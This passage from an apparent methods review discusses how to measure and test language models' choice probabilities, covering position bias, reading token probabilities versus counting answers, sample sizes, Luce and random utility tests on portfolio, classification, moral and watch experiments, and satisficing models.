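The correction assumes that the bonus adds the same amount to the log odds in both presentations. If the bonus were 3 when x came first but only 1 when y did, Δz would equal v + 1. We could not detect this error from the two presentations alone, because any two measurements fit some pair of values for v and b. Comparing menus is a partial check, since an estimated bonus that varies widely between menus probably depends on the options. The corrected share is also hypothetical, because every real prompt lists the options in some order. Someone who asks the imaginary model once will get an answer that depends mostly on that order, so the share for each order is worth reporting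 alongside the corrected one.

If all 20 answers to a menu are x, the odds estimated from those counts are infinite and the formula cannot be applied. For the commercial models in their study, Buchanan and Foster instead fitted one logit equation to the counts from all the menus, with a constant term that accounts for the average advantage of label A.

A menu of three options has six possible orders, and a menu of five has 120. Rotation needs only n presentations for a menu of n options. With three options, the orders xyz, yzx and zxy put each option in each position once. This balances positions but not the order of adjacent options, since y directly follows x in two of the three orders and never directly precedes it.

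### Counting answers or reading probabilities

Counting discards information, because a model that chose x with probability 0.51 and one that chose it with probability 0.99 will often give the same single answer. Sun and Zhang propose a measure that keeps this information. They call the first token that settles the choice the pivot token. In "I would choose Pampers", it is the token that begins the brand name. The "model belief" for an option is the probability of its token at that point, divided by the total probability of the tokens for all the options:

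b(j) = P(j) / [sum of P(k) over all options k].

What the paper calls a "belief" is the probability of a choice given the text written so far. Once a run reaches the pivot token, it chooses j with probability b(j), so the average belief over many runs converges to the true choice share. The texts before the pivot token must appear with their true probabilities, so the method needs temperature 1 without truncation, even when the software reports unscaled probabilities at the pivot token.

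Averaging beliefs gives a more precise estimate than counting. The variance of a single counted choice splits into two parts:

variance of the choice = variance of b across runs + average of b(1 − b).

The second part comes from the final draw, and reading the probability of A instead of sampling an answer eliminates it. In the previous section's example, A had probability 0.45 after 60 percent of the reasoning traces and 0.9 after the other 40 percent, so it was chosen 63 percent of the time overall. A sampled answer then has a variance of 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.233, while the probability has a variance of about 0.049. Reading probabilities would therefore take about a fifth as many runs to reach the same precision.

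In the diaper study, beliefs reduced the variance by more. Averaged over the 16 prices, it was 0.1109 for counted choices and 0.0046 for beliefs, a ratio of 24. Sun and Zhang then used both kinds of data to estimate how strongly a brand's price affected its utility in a multinomial logit model. They fitted the model to 13 of the prices and treated the estimate from all 1,000 counted choices at each price, −0.463, as the truth. With one run per price, the estimates over repeated resampling averaged −0.468 from beliefs and −8.754 from counted choices. With only one answer per price, the language model can seem to switch brands abruptly at some price, and the logit model fits an abrupt switch with a very large price effect.

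The researchers needed 5 runs per price with beliefs and 93 with counted choices to come within 10 percent of the true value with 95 percent probability. To come within 5 percent, they needed 16 and 383. From these figures, they concluded that reading probabilities saves about 95 percent of the computation. The advantage matters less with many runs. With 100 runs per price, the two methods gave almost the same average estimate and predicted choices at the three remaining prices about equally well.

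The saving depends on how much of the decision is still open at the pivot token. For a single-token answer, one reading is enough, apart from the small numerical variation described above. In the diaper study, GPT-4o wrote only a short opening before naming a brand, so most of the uncertainty remained at the brand token. A reasoning model may settle on an option long before it states its choice. The probabilities at the pivot token are then close to 0 or 1 in every run, and reading them is hardly better than counting choices. Sun and Zhang add that the provider may hide the reasoning, and that the pivot token can be hard to locate when a model weighs several options in its text.

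More precise readings do not correct a biased prompt. Pampers came before Huggies in every version of the diaper question, so any bonus for the first position affects both the counted shares and the beliefs. Also asking the question with Huggies first would have taken far less computation than reading probabilities saved.

The other limitation is access to token probabilities. Buchanan and Foster write that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's API exposes them, but Sun and Zhang obtained them for GPT-4o and Wasson and colleagues for GPT-5.2. Commercial APIs that do provide probabilities return them only for the most probable tokens. Wasson and colleagues collected the top 5 for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, 8 for Grok and 20 for Gemini. This was enough for two labels, which together held at least 98 percent of the probability in every model. With ten options and a list of five tokens, at least five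 options would be missing. The researcher would know only that each missing token was no more probable than the last one on the list, and would have to sample answers and count them to learn more.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading label probabilities at the first token is different from reading them at the pivot token, because a model may not start its reply with a label. If it starts with "I" 98 percent of the time, "A" 1.5 percent and "B" 0.5 percent, rescaling the label probabilities gives A a share of 75 percent, but this describes only the 2 percent of replies that start with a label. The replies that start with "I" could all choose B.

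Earlier models also showed disagreement of this kind. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers on multiple-choice questions, and concluded that the probabilities "heavily" misrepresent the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. The first-token probabilities were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt and more biased towards particular options. The mismatch was especially serious on sensitive topics, where a model is likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows a mismatch in Llama 2 7B Chat, and reports that written answers generally scored better than first-token answers on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

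These results concern models that are now old, and a strict prompt removes much of the problem. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, the two labels together averaged 99.99 percent of the first-token probability for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, so few replies could have started any other way. A low total probability on the labels is therefore a warning sign, and the researcher should then let the model write its answer and count the choices, or read the probabilities at the pivot token.

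Even when the total is high, a model may choose differently if it can explain itself first. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume first-token probabilities represent preferences, and that models which elaborate before answering have reached different conclusions in other studies. A researcher interested in answers given after reasoning therefore has to collect them directly. Sampling a few hundred full replies on a subset of menus would show how much they differ from the immediate answers.

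### How many draws

For a choice probability p and N independent answers, the standard error of the choice frequency is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error of an estimated choice probability p is largest at p = 0.5. At that value, 400 answers give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 points on either side. Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers, so reducing it to 1.25 points takes 1,600.

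Comparing an option's share across two menus requires more data than estimating its share in one, because both estimates contain sampling error. In the last section's example of a regularity violation, the share of x rose from 67 to 75 percent when z joined the menu. With 100 answers per menu, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points, so an 8-point rise could easily be due to chance. With 400 answers per menu, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, and the rise is 2.5 times that.

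Researchers need fewer answers per menu if they fit a model with few parameters to all the menus together. Buchanan and Foster asked for only 20 answers to each ordering of a menu when they estimated the risk aversion of commercial models. With 20 answers, a 50 percent share has a standard error of 11 percentage points, but each estimate drew on 400 menus in two orders, or up to 16,000 answers. Buchanan and Foster also show that menus near indifference contribute the most information per answer, and suggest concentrating a second round of queries on those menus. Using so few answers per menu depends on the fitted model being roughly right. Pooling answers across menus helps less in testing whether the Luce rule or random utility holds at all.

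Rare options may also never appear in the sample. If an option has probability p, the chance that it never appears in N answers is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of approximately 3/N. An option absent from 100 answers could therefore still have a probability of up to about 3 percent, and one absent from 2,000 answers up to about 0.15 percent. An option with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 answers. This matters most for satisficing, because it restricts which options ever receive a positive share.

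The number of menus grows quickly with the number of options. A set of n options has 2^n − 1 non-empty menus, of which n contain a single option and need no experiment. The table shows what a complete set of stochastic choice data requires when every menu is rotated and each presentation is answered 400 times.

| Options | All menus | Menus with a real choice | Presentations with rotation | Answers needed |
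|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 31 | 26 | 75 | 30,000 |
| 7 | 127 | 120 | 441 | 176,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,013 | 5,110 | 2,044,000 |

Testing five options is practical with one-token answers, but testing ten would take a lot of computation for a model that writes long reasoning traces. Using many menus also means making many comparisons. If a researcher tests 75 true hypotheses at the 5 percent level, about four will be rejected by chance. Lin recommends naming a small number of main tests in advance and adjusting their significance levels. Lin also suggests choosing the number of runs by precision, for example by sampling until the confidence interval narrows to a planned width. Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

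The standard error covers only the chance variation in answers to one prompt. Suppose that rewording a question typically moves the share of x by 10 points. Four thousand answers to one wording would measure the share for that wording to within a point, but would leave an uncertainty of about 10 points in the average across wordings. Twenty answers to each of 20 wordings would reduce that uncertainty to around 3 points with a tenth of the data. But 20 answers would give only a rough share for any single wording, and tests of choice theories need precise shares for individual prompts. Lin advises researchers to base sample sizes on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts or runs, rather than the raw count of answers. Whether separate conversations with one model can count as separate subjects depends on how the researcher defines a subject.

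## Do the choice frequencies of language models pass the Luce and random utility tests?

The choice frequencies of language models mostly fail the Luce and random utility tests. When researchers add an option to a menu, the odds of choosing one existing option over another usually change, which violates the Luce rule. Random utility allows many more patterns, but it also fails for two recent language models choosing between watches, and for most sets of choices in an experiment on moral dilemmas. The failures differ in size and in what they imply for a fitted model.

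### How the tests work

The usual test of IIA compares the log odds of x over y, ln[p(x, A)/p(y, A)], in menus with and without z. A shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1, and a shift of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7.

A model can fail this test and still have random utility. With three options, random utility is equivalent to regularity, the condition that no option gains share when the menu grows. With four options, regularity is not enough, as these illustrative shares of x show:

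| Menu | Share of x |
|---|---|
| {x, y} | 0.20 |
| {x, y, z} | 0.19 |
| {x, y, w} | 0.19 |
| {x, y, z, w} | 0.17 |

The share of x falls whenever the menu grows, so regularity holds. But adding z alone lowers the share of x by one percentage point, adding w alone lowers it by one point, and adding both lowers it by three. In a random utility model, adding z lowers the share of x by the total probability of the rankings that place z above x and x above y. That probability must be 0.01, and so must the corresponding probability for w. Adding both can therefore lower the share of x by at most 0.02, which is less than the drop of 0.03.

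The general condition covers every option a and every menu D that contains it:

sum of (−1)^k · p(a, E) over all menus E that contain D ≥ 0,

where k is the number of options in E that are not in D. In words, start with the share of a in D, subtract its share in each menu with one extra option, add its share in each menu with two extra options, and keep alternating. Under random utility, the result is the probability of drawing a ranking in which a beats everything else in D and loses to everything outside D. A probability cannot be negative, but in the example the sum is 0.20 − 0.19 − 0.19 + 0.17 = −0.01.

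These are the Block-Marschak conditions, also known as total monotonicity. Block and Marschak showed in 1959 that random utility implies them, as Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) recount in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are also sufficient when the data cover every menu. With n options there are n·2^(n−1) conditions, or 32 for four options and about 2.4 million for 18.

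### Portfolio menus

Buchanan and Foster tested IIA and five other properties. They built their menus from 170 investment portfolios with expected returns of 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations of 10 to 55 percent. Twelve models chose from these menus without reasoning first. Each diagnostic ranges from 0 to 1.

Completeness is the share of valid answers, and reflexivity is the score for treating identical portfolios alike. Monotonicity means preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and is unrelated to the Block-Marschak conditions. Transitivity means that a model which favours a over b and b over c also favours a over c. Continuity means that the model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than another to better. To test IIA, the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others.

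Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives three of the other scores, along with estimates of the utility scale κ and risk aversion β.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
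| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
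| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

The IIA score is 2/(1 + exp(s)), where s is the size of the shift in log odds. A score of 0.920 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.122 to a factor of about 15. These conversions are rough because the published scores are averages over many menus. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the researchers estimated the odds from 50 answers to each three-option menu, so sampling error alone would keep those scores below 1. Sampling error cannot explain the low scores of the open-weight models, because the researchers read those models' logits directly.

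The models' IIA scores are hard to compare because they depend on κ. A large κ turns any change in utility into a large change in log odds, which lowers the score. Gemma 4 has the lowest score and the largest κ, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score and the smallest κ. Dividing each model's typical shift in log odds by its κ reverses their order. The extra portfolio changes the comparison by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of expected return in Gemma 4 and about 4 points in Llama. Buchanan and Foster found the same effect when they trained three copies of one model towards the same risk aversion. With κ set to 1, 2 and 4, the copies' IIA scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496.

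The authors conclude that a model's order of preference is relatively stable but its intensity of preference is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. A further test on the seven open-weight models supports this. The authors showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14 percent of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42 percent of pairs designed to have equal utility.

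However, the order is stable partly because the transitivity scores come from odds corrected for position. Buchanan and Foster also suggest that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to extra options are closely related, but the correlation between the reflexivity and IIA scores in their table is only about 0.24. For example, Gemini scored 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on IIA, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 and 0.327.

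### What the risk estimates can support

The fitted utility of a portfolio is μ − βR, where μ is its expected return in percent and R is the sum of its squared return and squared standard deviation. All twelve estimates of β are positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, so every model is risk averse.

The difference is large enough to change decisions. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30, and another has a return of 15 percent and a standard deviation of 40. The second offers 5 more points of return, but its R is 825 higher, so a chooser should prefer it if β is below 5/825, or about 0.006. Under the fitted utilities, Claude 4.6 Sonnet is more likely to choose the riskier portfolio, and GPT-4o the safer one.

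But the estimates depend on the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the open-weight tests with two other wordings of the question, and with both, the estimate for Ministral, the most risk-averse model in the table, fell from 0.0114 to an ordinary 0.0043. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the same information appeared in a compact format, while Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The standard errors, at most 0.0004, do not include this variation.

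The scale is also less stable than a correct utility function would imply. The researchers had selected the original menus to make the estimates precise. On randomly selected menus, β changed little, but κ rose in all seven open-weight models, for example from 1.48 to 2.03 in Gemma 4. The share of variation that the utility function explained fell from 89–98 percent to 48–71 percent. A logit model fitted to these pairs can therefore usefully summarise which portfolio a language model will favour under one wording, but it predicts poorly how often the language model will choose that portfolio, especially when the menu includes a third one.

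Training can reduce the IIA violations. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a utility function with β = 0.0045 and estimated β at 0.00456 on new menus. The IIA score was 0.587 when the training rewarded only the right differences in utility, and rose to 0.800 when it also penalised position effects and changes in the odds. The softmax allows nearly constant odds across menus, but the network has to learn them.

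Whether reasoning would have the same effect is unclear. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Rationality* that models with reasoning switched on comply more often with completeness, transitivity, continuity and the independence axiom of expected utility theory. (That axiom concerns mixtures of gambles and is different from IIA.) They call economic studies of models without reasoning ungrounded. In a smaller check, however, Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves before answering, and the position effect grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus for the first position rose from about 4.5 to about 14 percentage points of expected return.

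### Options that almost nobody chooses

A plainly inferior portfolio might still affect a comparison by making another look better. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, also tried options unrelated to the question. They tested Jev, a commercial service that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before making 299,463 calls to it.

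The tasks had correct answers. In one, Jev had to label each customer's message to a bank with one of 77 purposes. For each message, the researchers recorded the odds between the correct label and the wrong label that Jev found most plausible, then added a third label. The main analysis used the 647 messages for which the two original labels had each received a probability of at least 5 percent.

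Jev returns slightly different probabilities when the same call is repeated, and this noise inflates the apparent size of any shift. The researchers therefore ran each set of options twice, squared the measured shift, and subtracted the average squared difference between repeated runs. On average, the result equals the square of the systematic shift.

In the two main datasets, every kind of added label shifted the log odds. A news topic unrelated to the message received at most 0.1 percent of the probability but still produced a typical shift of 0.20 to 0.23, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. The shifts went in different directions for different texts, so they averaged only 0.05 in favour of the correct label, and looking only at the average would miss most of the violation.

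Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label had a larger effect, with a typical shift of 0.43 to 0.52. The Luce rule treats the paraphrase as a full competitor, like "feline" in the pet example. If the paraphrase had the same weight as the wrong label, the rule would predict that the correct label's average share would fall from 0.656 to about 0.49. The share fell only to 0.640, because almost all of the paraphrase's share of 0.124 came from the wrong label.

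This result contradicts the Luce rule but is easy to reconcile with random utility. A ranking that puts the correct label first will usually keep it first when another version of the wrong label is added. Both original labels were chosen less often on average, as regularity requires. Rajput and colleagues leave a proper test of regularity to future work and suggest fitting a nested logit, in which similar options form groups and compete mainly with each other. Fitting such a model is a better response to this kind of failure than abandoning utility.

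The shifts also grew with the length of the menu. When the menu was padded with unrelated labels, the typical shift was 0.26 with four options and 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1.02 changes the odds by a factor of 2.8. Weights estimated from short menus are therefore unlikely to predict choices from long ones.

Two comparison systems suggest that the log odds shift because the model sees the options together. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then rescales the scores, and adding an option shifted its log odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, saw the whole list in its prompt, and its log odds typically shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also kept the relative scores nearly constant, but the highest-scoring option was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. A researcher can obtain scores that satisfy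 IIA this way, but they are not a substitute for the choices the system makes from a list.

These are classification tasks, so the violations do not necessarily reflect inconsistent preferences. A careful reader can use an extra label to judge how narrowly to interpret the others. This explanation is plausible when the extra label is a similar purpose from the bank's list, but much less plausible when it is an unrelated news topic.

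### Moral choices and the effect of pooling

Neither experiment tested random utility itself, but Wasson and colleagues did, using only pairs of options. Each option was a one-sentence description of a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as physical care, loyalty and fairness. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the model had to say which violation was morally worse. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, ranging from the most to the least severe, and presented each set in two orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities.

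For pairs, the conditions for random utility take a different form. Any three options must satisfy

p(x, {x, y}) + p(y, {y, z}) − p(x, {x, z}) ≤ 1.

These triangle inequalities are sufficient for up to five options, but seven require further conditions. Whether the majority choices form a ranking is a separate question. Suppose a model always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time. The ranking xyz agrees with at least half the choices in every pair, yet random utility fails, because every ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. Now suppose the model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each 60 percent of the time. No single ranking fits these majorities, but a mixture of rankings reproduces the shares. High transitivity scores like those in the portfolio study therefore do not show that random utility holds.

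In 36 of the 60 sets that Wasson and colleagues tested, the options could be ranked so that the model chose the higher-ranked option in every pair with a probability of at least 50 percent. Only 8 sets met a stricter threshold of 90 percent. Random utility fitted 13 sets. It fitted 5 of the 12 sets for GPT-5.2, 5 of 12 for DeepSeek V3.2, 3 of 12 for Grok, and none for Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

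When a set passes only the first test, a researcher can report which violation the model usually picks as worse but cannot explain the exact shares as draws from a population of rankings, however many rankings it includes. The pass rates do not measure how badly the other sets failed. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models, so sampling error cannot explain even a narrow failure.

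Averaging the 12 probabilities for each pair changed the results. Four of the five models then passed both the single-ranking test at the 50 percent level and the random utility test. Gemini was one of them, although none of its 12 separate sets passed the random utility test. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking in the averaged data matched none of the rankings in their separate sets.

Averaging makes the tests easier to pass because it moves inconsistent probabilities towards one half. If every pair is at 50 percent, the left side of the triangle inequality is 0.5, well below the limit. Passing with pooled shares is therefore weak evidence that a model's choices fit random utility in any one context. A mixture of random utility models is itself a random utility model, so if the pooled shares fail, at least one of the separate sets fails too.

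### Eighteen watches

Pooled shares failed a test in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose one Apple Watch to buy from a list giving each watch's size, colour, band and price. The 8,807 menus, drawn from 18 watches, included every pair, every set of three and a random 3 percent of the larger sets. Each model answered each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in a new random order each time.

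To test random utility, the researchers measured the distance between the observed shares and the nearest set of shares that random utility could produce. Imagine writing all the shares in one long list, with an entry for each watch in each menu. An agent with a single fixed ranking would have a list of zeros and ones. Random utility allows any weighted average of such lists. The distance is the smallest value, over all these averages, of

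√(sum of squared differences between observed and predicted shares).

It is zero only if some random utility model fits every observed menu exactly. Eighteen watches have about 6.4 quadrillion rankings, far too many to check one at a time, so Chang and colleagues used the Block-Marschak conditions instead. These conditions require choice shares from every menu, but the experiment covered only some menus, so their program could fill in the missing shares with any values that satisfied the conditions.

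The distance was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna (95 percent confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.22 for DeepSeek (5.5 to 9.0). The researchers compared these distances with 10,000 simulated resamples of the data, and both p-values were 0.000.

A distance of 13 is hard to interpret because it adds up errors from the whole experiment. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of shares in the menus, roughly 73,000, gives a typical error per share of about 4.9 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and 2.7 for DeepSeek. These are minimum errors, since they come from the best-fitting random utility model. They are not trivial, because the average share in the larger menus is only about 11 percent. The total distance does not show whether the errors are spread evenly or come from a few menus with bad fits.

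The p-values are much less informative. Sampling error shrinks as the number of answers grows, but a real departure from random utility does not, so a large enough sample will reject the theory however small the departure is. Each model gave more than 17 million answers. The half-width of DeepSeek's confidence interval, about 1.8, is a conservative limit on how far sampling error could move the distance, and corresponds to less than 0.7 percentage points per share. With 100 answers per menu instead of 2,000, the limit would be about 7.9, which is larger than DeepSeek's distance of 7.22.

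Chang and colleagues interpret the distances as showing that GPT-6 Luna departs further from rationality than DeepSeek, and report that the difference is statistically significant at the 10 percent level. But the comparison has the same weakness as the IIA scores. GPT-6 Luna's interval is narrower even though both models gave the same number of answers, which suggests that its choices were more concentrated on a few watches. When choices are concentrated, an inconsistency shifts large shares from one watch to another, so it adds more to the distance than the same inconsistency would if the choices were close to even. Top-p truncation can also cause violations of regularity, so if the provider applied it, part of either distance could come from the decoder.

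The random listing order does not explain the failure. Suppose all 18 watches were shuffled once and every menu listed them in that order. Averaging the choice shares over all possible shuffles would give the same pooled shares as shuffling each menu separately. If the choices under every shuffle were consistent with random utility, the average would be too. It is not, so the models must violate random utility under at least some fixed listing orders.

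Because the choice frequencies fail the random utility test, no random utility model can fit them exactly. The Luce rule, the probit and the usual nested logit are all random utility models, so none of them can have a smaller distance from the data than those reported above. Allowing for more varied tastes would not help either. A closer fit requires a model in which the menu affects how the options compare or which ones receive attention. The result therefore rules out a fixed mixture of personas with stable rankings, but it does not rule out a mixture that changes with the menu or a satisficing agent whose search order varies from menu to menu.

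## What choice frequencies would a satisficing agent produce?

A satisficing agent with fixed standards would vary its choices only among the options it considers good enough. It would sometimes choose each of these from every menu that contains it, and it would never choose any other option when a good-enough one was available. If a menu had no good-enough option, the agent would make the same choice from it every time. These predictions require fixed preferences, no ties in utility and full support, meaning that every option has some chance of coming first in the search. Aguiar and colleagues prove what still holds when they relax the assumptions about search and ties. Other economists have made the threshold or the agent's attention random instead of the search order, and these versions predict different frequencies.

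### How the model works

For each menu A, the model has a probability distribution over the orders in which the agent might search. Together with the utilities and the threshold, this distribution determines the choice probability p(a, A):

- If a is good enough, p(a, A) is the chance that the agent reaches a before any other good-enough option.
- If a is not good enough but something else in A is, p(a, A) is 0.
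- If nothing in A is good enough, p(a, A) is 1 for the best option and 0 for the others.

Aguiar and colleagues give the example of a traveller searching a bookshop for a book that is funny, well reviewed and long enough to last a flight. The search order may vary because the traveller sometimes browses alphabetically and sometimes by genre, or because the shop puts thrillers at the front one week and romantic comedies the next. The model covers both cases, so the randomness can come from the agent or from a presentation that the researcher does not observe.

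Their numerical example has three options and six search orders:

| Search order | Probability | Choice if only a and b are good enough | Choice if all three are good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/12 | a | a |
| a, c, b | 1/6 | a | a |
| b, a, c | 1/3 | b | b |
| b, c, a | 1/24 | b | b |
| c, a, b | 1/8 | a | c |
| c, b, a | 1/4 | b | c |

When only a and b are good enough, the agent picks a if it examines a before b, which happens with probability 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 3/8. Otherwise it picks b, with probability 5/8. It never picks c, although it examines c first in three searches out of eight. If all three options are good enough, the agent picks the first one it examines, so the shares of a, b and c are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. If none is good enough, the agent examines all three and picks the best, so the search order has no effect.

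### Two axioms

Satisficing can fit any choice probabilities if the search orders can follow any distribution in each menu. We therefore can't predict anything about an agent's choices from the fact that it satisfices unless we also make an assumption about how it searches.

The assumption that Aguiar and colleagues add is full support. If the data cover every menu, the good-enough options are then exactly the ones that always have a positive share. (The authors assume that at least one option is good enough. This is harmless, because a threshold that only the best option reaches leads to the same choices as a threshold that nothing reaches.)

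Two axioms then describe the model completely. The first is that randomness occurs only among options that always have a positive share, so any other option has a share of either 0 or 1 in each menu.

The second axiom is that revealed preference has no cycles. If the agent ever chooses a from a menu, it reveals that a is at least as good as everything else there, and strictly better than anything it never chooses from that menu. If a chain of such comparisons leads from a to b, the agent's choices cannot reveal b to be strictly better than a on any menu.

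Aguiar and colleagues give a set of choice probabilities that violates each axiom:

| Menu | Violates the first axiom | Violates the second axiom |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a 100% | a 100% |
| {b, c} | b 50%, c 50% | b 100% |
| {a, c} | a 100% | c 100% |
| {a, b, c} | a 100% | a 100% |

In the middle column, the agent sometimes chooses b and sometimes c from {b, c}, which can happen only if both are good enough. If b is good enough, the agent should sometimes come across it first in {a, b} and choose it, but it never does. The second axiom holds in this column, since a is revealed to be better than b and c, and b and c are revealed to be equally good.

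In the right-hand column, nothing is random, so the first axiom holds. One option in each pair always wins, and it must have the higher utility, either because it is the only one that is good enough or because neither is good enough and it is the better one. Utility would then have to fall from a to b, from b to c and from c to a, which is impossible.

The axioms are also sufficient, since a suitable agent can be built from any data that satisfy them. Choices among the options outside the always-chosen group are certain and contain no cycles, so they give a ranking. The threshold is set above the utilities of all these options, and the members of the group can have any utilities above the threshold. For each menu, the search orders are set so that each member comes before the other members as often as it was chosen from that menu.

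An agent can violate the first axiom without comparing every option. Suppose that only a is good enough and that the agent is indifferent between b and c. If it breaks the tie at random, its choice frequencies match the middle column exactly. Aguiar and colleagues prove that when ties are allowed, the second axiom is the only remaining restriction.

*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) instead describes satisficers who take the last option in their search order if they find nothing satisfactory. If only a is satisfactory and the agent is equally likely to examine b or c last, this rule again produces the middle column. The first axiom therefore also tests whether the agent goes back for the best option when its search fails.

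Data satisfy both axioms trivially if every option has a positive share in every menu, because all the options can then count as good enough. This makes the axioms hard to use on answers sampled from a softmax, which gives every option a positive probability. At the other extreme, an agent with only one good-enough option is indistinguishable from an ordinary maximiser.

### One search distribution for every menu

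Under the two axioms, the search distribution can still change from menu to menu, so satisficing can violate regularity. Suppose that a and b are good enough and that the agent is equally likely to examine either first when they are the only options. Adding a third good-enough option might change the display so that the agent examines a first 70 percent of the time. The share of a would then rise from 50 to 70 percent, which no random utility model can explain. (The numbers in this example are illustrative, as are those in the rest of the section unless a source is named.)

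Aguiar and colleagues therefore consider a stricter version, in which the agent draws a search order for all the options from one fixed distribution and skips any that are missing from the menu. This would be reasonable if the search order depended on how noticeable each option was. For instance, someone might usually notice a book with a bright pink cover before a dark brown one, whatever else was on the shelf.

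Each draw now gives a ranking, with the good-enough options first, in search order, and the other options after them, from best to worst. From any menu, the agent chooses the highest-ranked available option, so its choices follow a random utility model. In the numerical example with a and b good enough, the six search orders reduce to the ranking abc with probability 3/8 and bac with probability 5/8.

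The converse requires the two axioms as well as random utility. If complete data satisfy all three, a researcher can use the order in which the random rankings place the always-chosen options as a search order. This version of satisficing is therefore exactly the overlap between full-support satisficing and random utility.

The data that violate the first axiom lie outside this overlap but still fit random utility. For example, half of the draws could have the ranking abc and half acb, as they would for people who all like a best but disagree about b and c. A satisficer instead varies its choice among the best options and chooses consistently among the worst.

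If some search orders can have zero probability, assuming a single search distribution is not enough to distinguish satisficing from random utility. Any random utility model can be rewritten as satisficing by calling every option good enough and treating the random rankings as search orders. Aguiar and colleagues illustrate satisficing with four options, of which a and b are good enough and c is better than d. If all 24 search orders are equally likely, a and b are each chosen half the time whenever both are available, either one is always chosen over c and d, and c is always chosen over d.

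A second agent could consider all four options good enough and search in the order abcd half of the time and bacd the other half. Its choice probabilities would match the first agent's in every menu. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether c loses to a because c is below the threshold or because the agent always reaches a first.

The restrictions on complete data, when no two options have equal utility, are therefore:

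| | Search distribution can vary by menu | Same search distribution for every menu |
|---|---|---|
| Every option can come first | Two axioms | Two axioms and random utility |
| Some options may never come first | None | Random utility |

The right-hand column applies to the watch experiment by Chang and colleagues, who shuffled the list before every answer and found that both models failed the random utility test. A model that read each list from the top and took the first watch that reached a fixed threshold would have passed, because shuffling would have given it the same search distribution in every menu. Satisficing can explain the failure only if the threshold depended on the menu or the search did not follow the list order.

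A fixed population of satisficers with different utilities, thresholds and search orders would not explain it either, because each one would behave as if it had a single ranking.

### What the choices reveal about the agent

If full support holds and the data cover every menu and satisfy the two axioms, a researcher can recover the set of good-enough options, the ranking of the options below the threshold, and the chance that each good-enough option comes before the others in the search. The data reveal the ranking because the agent always picks the best available option when none is good enough. If the search distribution is the same for every menu, the researcher can also recover the chance that a comes before b for any two good-enough options a and b.

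A researcher cannot recover the agent's ranking of options above the threshold from its choices. In the numerical example, b has the larger share because the agent tends to reach it first, but a could have a much higher utility. More data would not help, because differences in utility above the threshold never affect what the agent does. Fitting the Luce rule to these choices would give a and b weights in the ratio of three to five, and a researcher who treated those weights as utilities could put the two options in the wrong order.

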